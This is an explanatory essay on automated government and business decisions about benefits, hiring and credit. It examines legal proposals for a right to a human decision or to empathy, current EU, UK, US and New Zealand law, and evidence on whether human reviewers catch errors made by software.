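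These are reasons to inform people before asking them and to interpret their answers carefully, but not to ignore them. If being judged by software feels degrading, that feeling is itself a harm, and under the argument from respect it matters even when the decision is correct. People's behaviour is no better guide to what they accept. In Wang's study, job seekers rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 out of 5 but their intention to apply to employers who use it at 3.24. People who need work apply anyway, so a large number of applications does not mean that applicants approve.

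### The people nobody asks

Nearly all these participants were students or people who answer paid surveys online. South Africans without a smartphone, or women in rural Togo without a phone, would not be among them. Dong and colleagues did include benefit claimants, but only current ones, so their claimant samples left out people who had been refused benefits or had never applied.

Dong and colleagues warn that a badly balanced system could deter people who need benefits from applying, because they fear a false accusation of fraud. Surveys of claimants would then understate objections to automation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people qualify for a benefit and 700 apply. If 40 per cent of the applicants and 90 per cent of the others want a person to decide, that is 55 per cent of everyone who qualifies, but a survey of applicants would show 40 per cent. If the agency then automated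 its decisions and 100 of the applicants who objected stopped applying, the survey figure would fall to 30 per cent, or 180 of the remaining 600. The agency might take that as a sign that people were getting used to the software.

An agency could reach some of the missing people by interviewing them in person at food banks, clinics and advice centres, or by using other public records to sample people who probably qualify but do not claim. It could also contact everyone who started an application and abandoned it, which is cheap because it already has their contact details.

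Some people, such as Doug Straub, who cannot speak, need others to say what they would want. The evidence that outsiders misjudge claimants is a reason to give that role to someone who knows the claimant's life in detail, as Straub's father does, rather than to an official who tries to imagine it.

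## Should people have a right to a human decision, or to human empathy?

Lehn Straub can describe his son's life to an official, but that helps only if the official has to listen and can act on what he says. Legal scholars disagree about what the law should guarantee. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) concludes that people should not be able to insist that a person decide their case. Coglianese, in *Law and Empathy in the Automated State*, agrees but proposes a right to human empathy instead. Ranchordás wants governments to design services around the people who struggle with them and to forgive honest mistakes.

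### The case against a human decision

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues that human judgement shapes every automated decision, because people choose a system's data and goals. A right to a human decision therefore adds something only if a person looks at the case after the software has classified the applicant.

The best argument for a right to a human decision comes from a story told by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. When Catherine Taylor applied for federal housing assistance in Arkansas, an automated background check confused her with another woman and flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because a conscientious official looked into the result. Taylor could have explained it immediately, but the automated check gave her no chance to.

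Huq finds the case troubling but doubts that a general right to human review would leave fewer people in Taylor's position. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal judges no longer had to follow the sentencing guidelines, which work like a simple formula. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. In other studies, probation officers who overrode a risk score made its predictions less accurate. Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes in 2018, under pressure from residents, and the people who took over had a far lower success rate.

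He also expects wealth, education and social class to predict who appeals, so the people with the strongest cases would not necessarily come forward. Some appellants would win money they were not entitled to, which under a fixed budget would leave less for others. For many benefits, the law specifies which facts determine eligibility. If eligibility depends only on income and savings, nothing else an applicant tells a reviewer can change the lawful decision.

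Supporters of the right often say that a human decision shows more respect. Huq answers that applicants may feel humiliated when a powerful stranger examines their failings and ranks them within minutes, and that impersonal software could spare them this. He also argues that the hope for mercy cannot justify the right, because nobody is entitled to mercy.

Huq suggests a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. At a minimum, the system would have to avoid flawed training data and meet the industry's usual standards. Fixing a system helps everyone it would have wronged, whereas an appeal usually helps one person.

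His evidence is stronger against some kinds of review than others. A probation officer who overrides a score is trusting a hunch over a forecast, but the official who helped Taylor was correcting a file that described the wrong woman, which takes no skill at forecasting. Taylor also needed somewhere to live before anyone could redesign the database. A background check that is right about 99.8 per cent of applicants might well meet industry standards, but it would still be wrong about 1,000 out of 500,000.

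Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object more generally to arguments that start from how badly people decide. They argue that these overlook the emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about human beings. Huq partly agrees, since he thinks software is currently unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component. That exception could cover many decisions, because deciding whether someone is too ill to work and choosing the score at which a claim succeeds both involve a judgement about what society may reasonably expect of people.

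### What American courts weigh

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that states must give welfare recipients an oral hearing with a neutral decision-maker before ending their benefits. The Court wanted to prevent wrongful terminations, but the ruling also meant that recipients could put their case to a person. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court ruled that people on disability benefits were not entitled to such a hearing before their benefits ended. It weighed three factors that courts still use to decide how much procedure the Constitution requires.

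Under these factors, the Constitution requires a hearing roughly when *dL* is greater than *C*, where *L* is the harm to someone who wrongly loses a benefit, *d* is how much a hearing lowers the chance of that happening, and *C* is the hearing's cost to the government.

Suppose wrongly cutting off a family's benefit costs the family 5,000, and a hearing costs 400. If officials wrongly cut off 15 families in every 100 and hearings would reduce that to 5, each hearing prevents an average of 500 in harm, which is more than it costs, so the government must hold it. If software wrongly cuts off only 4 in 100 and hearings would reduce that to 2, each hearing prevents an average of just 100 in harm, so the government need not hold it. More accurate software therefore weakens people's claim to a hearing, even when losing the benefit would hurt them as much as before.

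Coglianese objects that the test leaves out the value of being listened to. In effect, he would have courts add a term, *H*, for that value and require contact with a person when *dL* + *H* is greater than *C*. In the second example, *H* would have to exceed 300. He doesn't propose a way to measure *H*, but wants courts to ask whether an interest is important enough that agencies must offer people extra contact and help alongside an automated process. Losing an income would probably qualify, but booking a campsite would not.

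The American job seekers valued an appeal about equally whatever the system's error rate, which gives some reason to think that *H* is above zero. But a court would struggle to estimate *H*, and an agency short of money would argue for a low value.

Coglianese thinks that if software took over the paperwork, government employees could spend more time listening to applicants. According to one study he cites, American federal employees spend less than an hour of their working week communicating with people outside their agencies. He rejects a right to a human decision because human decisions often lack empathy, and because the public would lose any accuracy and fairness gained by using software.

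### Being heard by someone who cannot help

Under this proposal, the person listening would usually not make the decision. In Allan Lind's experiment, a decision seemed fairer to participants even when they spoke too late to influence it, though speaking beforehand had a larger effect. But the participants had little to lose. Lehn Straub, who had a great deal to lose, felt that his hearings had been pointless.

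A listener with no power to change a decision can still help by explaining a refusal, pointing out a deadline or finding help elsewhere. But an agency could also use sympathetic staff to calm people it intends to keep treating badly. Someone who feels better after the conversation may not appeal, and the agency then keeps money it owes them.

The listener needs only some authority over the outcome to avoid this. They could be allowed to correct a recorded fact and run the system again, keep payments going while someone checks, and pass an unusual case to an official who can depart from the usual result. The power to correct facts would have been enough for Catherine Taylor, but it was not enough for Will Safranek in Nebraska, whose index stayed the same after the department corrected several of his answers.

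Coglianese allows for some exceptions in a footnote. He suggests that a system could report a confidence level for each result, and that officials could show mercy only where that level is low. This would keep exceptions from undermining the rule and direct officials to cases where the system is most likely to be wrong.

A confidence score depends on the recorded data, which may be wrong. Safranek only just missed the next tier, so his case would look uncertain. Doug Straub was well below it, so his result would look much more certain, even if the answers behind it were doubtful. Taylor's background check presumably looked conclusive.

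Suppose a system refuses 1,000 people, 100 with low confidence and 900 with high confidence. Of these refusals, 30 of the low-confidence ones and 27 of the high-confidence ones are wrong. Reviewing only the low-confidence refusals is efficient, since nearly a third of them are wrong, but it would miss almost half of the 57 mistaken refusals. Applicants who dispute a recorded fact should therefore get a review regardless of the system's confidence.

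These exceptions are also mostly corrections rather than mercy, which Huq describes as an official's discretion to soften a consequence the law would otherwise impose. If a woman misses a deadline because she is having chemotherapy, the system can give the highest possible confidence score to the finding that she missed it. That score would steer officials away from her case, even though she needs someone to forgive the missed deadline.

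### Forgiving honest mistakes

Ranchordás's proposal covers that woman. Before making any decisions, agencies would ask whether a service needs automating at all. They would also keep a route for people who can't use the internet, and offer more than an automated email when a decision could change someone's life.

Good design can prevent the mistakes that people would otherwise need an official to forgive. Estonian law forbids public bodies from asking people for information the state already holds. Instead of filling in an application, parents of a newborn confirm a proposal from the state that lists the benefits they qualify for. Ranchordás warns that larger countries can't easily copy Estonia, which is small and has good internet infrastructure. Still, a benefit that arrives without a form helps shy or confused people as much as anyone, without relying on an official's empathy.

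Ranchordás proposes that agencies should have a duty to forgive after a decision, in limited circumstances such as severe illness or extreme poverty. An agency might excuse a missed deadline, allow more time to find evidence or hold another hearing. It might also have to prove whatever its software flags, instead of leaving the citizen to disprove it. That last measure would probably do the most good, since most Robodebt debts arose when people did not manage to show that they owed nothing.

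Some legal protection for people who make mistakes already exists. In 2020 the Dutch Council of State excused people who had missed a deadline because the government had published a building permit under an inconspicuous "Other Information" tab. France gave citizens a right to make a mistake in 2018. Someone who breaks an administrative rule for the first time and corrects the mistake generally avoids a penalty, unless the administration proves bad faith or fraud.

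*Empathy as a Public Value* (Beck and Ranchordas, 2024) treats empathy mainly as behaviour, such as adapting communication and responding with suitable measures. Officials can therefore meet a duty of empathy without feeling sorry for anyone. The paper also warns against reserving empathy for groups usually seen as vulnerable. A well-off man going through a painful divorce may be unable to cope with official forms, while someone with a learning disability may manage well with a supportive partner.

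That flexibility makes it hard to say who qualifies, and Ranchordás accepts that officials will need further guidance. If officials decide case by case, people who explain themselves well will get more forgiveness. Writing forgiveness into the rules would solve part of this problem. Software could waive the penalty for everyone's first mistake without asking for an explanation, unless the agency had evidence of fraud. A few cheats would escape one penalty, though they would still have to repay the money. In Michigan, such a rule would have cut a typical bill from $15,000 to $3,000, even for someone who did owe the $3,000.

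### The law in December 2026

The European Union comes closest to a right to a human decision. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the automation is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. A company relying on a contract or on consent must still let people ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A government can pass a law to automate benefit decisions, so the right is weakest where people have the least choice of provider.

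The word "solely" might have let organisations avoid the rule by having someone sign each decision. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to lend. In February 2025 it considered a case in which a phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The court ruled that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. Neither ruling settles how good a human review must be. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* criticises Article 22 for offering no way to judge the quality of human reviews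 done after an automated decision.

The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or when it is used for recruitment or credit scoring. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits and overriding them. Article 86 gives people affected by decisions made with these systems a right to a clear explanation of the AI's role. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

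These duties leave important gaps. The rule on benefits covers public authorities and organisations acting for them, so it may not cover a charity distributing its own aid, as *AllotNet* points out. The Act's preamble also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. This would probably have excluded Robodebt's averaging method, although the method was at least as harmful as many systems that use machine learning.

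Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now make solely automated decisions more freely, unless the decisions rely on sensitive data such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved. Organisations must tell people about significant decisions made this way and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Since disability claims depend on health records, the stricter rules should still apply to many benefit decisions.

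The United States has no general right to a human decision, though welfare recipients still have a right to the *Goldberg* hearing. From January 2027, rules written by California's privacy regulator will generally let people opt out of businesses' automated decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, unless the business lets them appeal to someone with authority to overturn the result. Colorado's definition of a meaningful review, due to take effect the same month, also requires the reviewer to consider the primary evidence.

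### New Zealand's wager

New Zealand has gone furthest in the other direction. Its Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Act became law on 4 June 2026, according to the New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026). The Act lets the Ministry of Social Development approve automated systems to "make any decision, exercise any power" under specified provisions, with appropriate safeguards. 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026) reports that the ministry says it does not plan to use generative AI such as ChatGPT. The change took effect on 1 July, and the ministry's *Instrument amending Welfare Programmes* (2026) brought nine welfare programmes into line with it in September.

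Louise Upston, the minister responsible, says that the ministry will automate only straightforward decisions that need no discretion, and that case managers will have more time for their clients. The New Zealand Government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026) adds that the law requires the ministry to manage bias, be transparent and keep appropriate human oversight. This is close to Coglianese's plan. But the power in the Act covers "any decision" under the specified provisions, and the restriction to simple cases is a minister's assurance. A later minister could drop that restriction without asking Parliament to change the Act's wording.

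Parliament had little chance to narrow the power. According to *Digital welfare dystopia reloading in New Zealand with new robo law*, by the campaign group Blueprint for Free Speech, it passed the bill under urgency, a procedure for skipping the usual stages, with no select committee hearings or public submissions. The Green Party (2026) objected that a computer cannot weigh what a family needs to put food on the table this week, or see whether the rules fit the family's situation.

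A more practical worry is staffing. The Public Service Association's *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026) argues that the ministry has lost hundreds of people and can no longer monitor its automated decisions properly. The union cites an earlier law change, also passed under urgency, after which the ministry wrongly suspended some people's payments. The union has an interest in keeping jobs, and because people were processing that change, the mistakes also support the case for better software. But the union is right that software creates time for listening only if the government keeps enough staff to listen, rather than using the saved hours to cut the budget.

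### Do reviewers catch the mistakes?

Most of these laws rely on a person to check what the software does. Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people mostly can't do the checking these policies expect, and that the promise of oversight makes a faulty system look acceptable and lets its makers and the agency shift blame for its mistakes to the staff who use it.

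Green's earlier experiments with the computer scientist Yiling Chen help explain why. They asked people to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend or miss court, and gave some participants a risk assessment. Those participants still predicted less accurately than the assessment alone, and they couldn't tell how accurate either they or the assessment had been. In response to the assessment, they also raised their estimates of risk more for Black defendants than for white ones.

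Three Dutch experiments by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), the last with 1,345 civil servants, did not support the plausible explanation that people trust computers too much. Participants did not follow an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, they followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human. The civil servants did not do this, perhaps because the childcare benefits scandal had recently made officials more careful.

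If reviewers defer to any advice they have no good grounds to reject, they need better grounds for disagreeing, and telling them not to trust computers will achieve little. Michigan's experience fits this, since its staff still approved thousands of false fraud findings.

Human review can also protect people at the wrong stage. In Britain's trial of AI to select Universal Credit claims, staff decide every case, which satisfies a demand for human decisions, but the software helps to choose who has to produce bank statements and answer questions. The Administrative Fairness Lab says that earlier tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside Britain. Even if the final decision is fair, someone whose payments were correct may have worried for months.

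Better selection could still help claimants. If 21 per cent of reviews find an error, as the Lab estimates, finding 100 errors takes about 476 reviews, including 376 of people whose payments were right. A model that doubled the success rate to 42 per cent would cut those numbers to 238 and 138. The department says its reviews have saved £1.7 billion and that it will consider alternatives if the model performs poorly. To judge the model's performance, it needs to review some claims at random and compare the results. It also needs to publish how often the model wrongly selects people in each group, which it could do without revealing the criteria it wants to keep from fraudsters.

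### What a real review needs

A reviewer needs enough time to examine the evidence. Nevada planned to have an AI tool draft rulings on contested unemployment claims from hearing transcripts and documents, with a human referee approving each one. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) reports that the aim was to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. At about 150 spoken words a minute, an hour's hearing produces a transcript of around 9,000 words, of which someone reading 250 words a minute would get through 1,250 in five minutes. The referee could check that the draft made sense, but not that it matched what the witnesses had said.

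Reviewers also need information that did not come from the system, including the original documents and conversations with the applicant. A summary by the same software will usually leave out whatever the software missed. The Dutch officials who reviewed high-risk applications didn't know why the model had picked those cases, so they could not check its reasons.

Formal authority to overrule the software also has to work in practice. In Nevada, a referee who agrees with the draft signs it, while one who disagrees revises it and the department investigates the discrepancy. These investigations are a good way to find faults in the software, but they also give busy referees an incentive to agree. The department could remove that incentive by investigating a random sample of agreements too.

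Finally, a reviewer should record their reasons and the evidence behind them, so that the applicant can challenge specific points and an auditor can check for favouritism. If software drafts the reasons, a well-written record no longer shows that anyone thought about the case. Reviewers could write a sentence or two on the main disputed point before they see the draft. This would take a few minutes and make it much harder to sign without reading the case.

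An agency can measure how well human review catches mistakes. It could add 50 files with known mistakes to the reviewers' queue without telling them, and count how many they catch. If they catch 20, their review removes about 40 per cent of mistakes of that kind, and the agency can use that figure to decide whether the software is safe enough. The share of decisions that reviewers overturn is a worse measure, because a low figure could mean excellent software or inattentive reviewers. Green would require agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt a system.

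### Who gets the exceptions

Even good reviewers mostly see the cases people bring them. Disability claimants with a representative won nearly three times as often as those without one, and part of that gap probably comes from knowing what to say. Levesque (2024) uses "analog privilege" for an arrangement in which elites keep access to human judgement while everyone else gets automated decisions.

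Suppose a system wrongly refuses 1,000 people, and half of them have a lawyer or a confident relative to help. Of those 500, 40 per cent appeal and 60 per cent of the appeals succeed, so the agency corrects 120 refusals. Of the 500 without help, 10 per cent appeal and 30 per cent of the appeals succeed, so it corrects 15. Everyone has the same right to a review, but people with help are eight times as likely to have their refusal corrected.

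Abolishing appeals would make the groups equal, but only by abandoning the 135 people whom appeals helped. It would be better for the agency to look for mistakes itself. If it kept appeals and also reviewed one refusal in five at random, gathered the missing evidence and corrected half of the mistakes it found, the reviews would help 50 people in each group. Among people without help, that is more than three times as many as appeals alone would reach. The reviews would cost money, because the agency would also have to check many refusals that were correct.

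Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, take a position between Huq's proposal to repair automated systems and a human decision for everyone. They argue that American proposals focus on regulating systems in advance, and that people also need an individual right to contest a decision, modelled on due process. Software could still make the first decision. This right is stronger than Coglianese's right to empathy if the person hearing the challenge can change the result, and it would give Taylor an answer sooner than Huq's proposal would.

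Contesting a decision can also help people who never complain, if the agency has to look for the same fault in other cases. Australia's department did not do so after the 2017 tribunal ruling against income averaging. With such a duty in place, the official who found that a background check had confused Catherine Taylor with another woman would have reported the error. That official's agency would then have had to recheck everyone the same check had flagged, including those who had assumed the computer was right.
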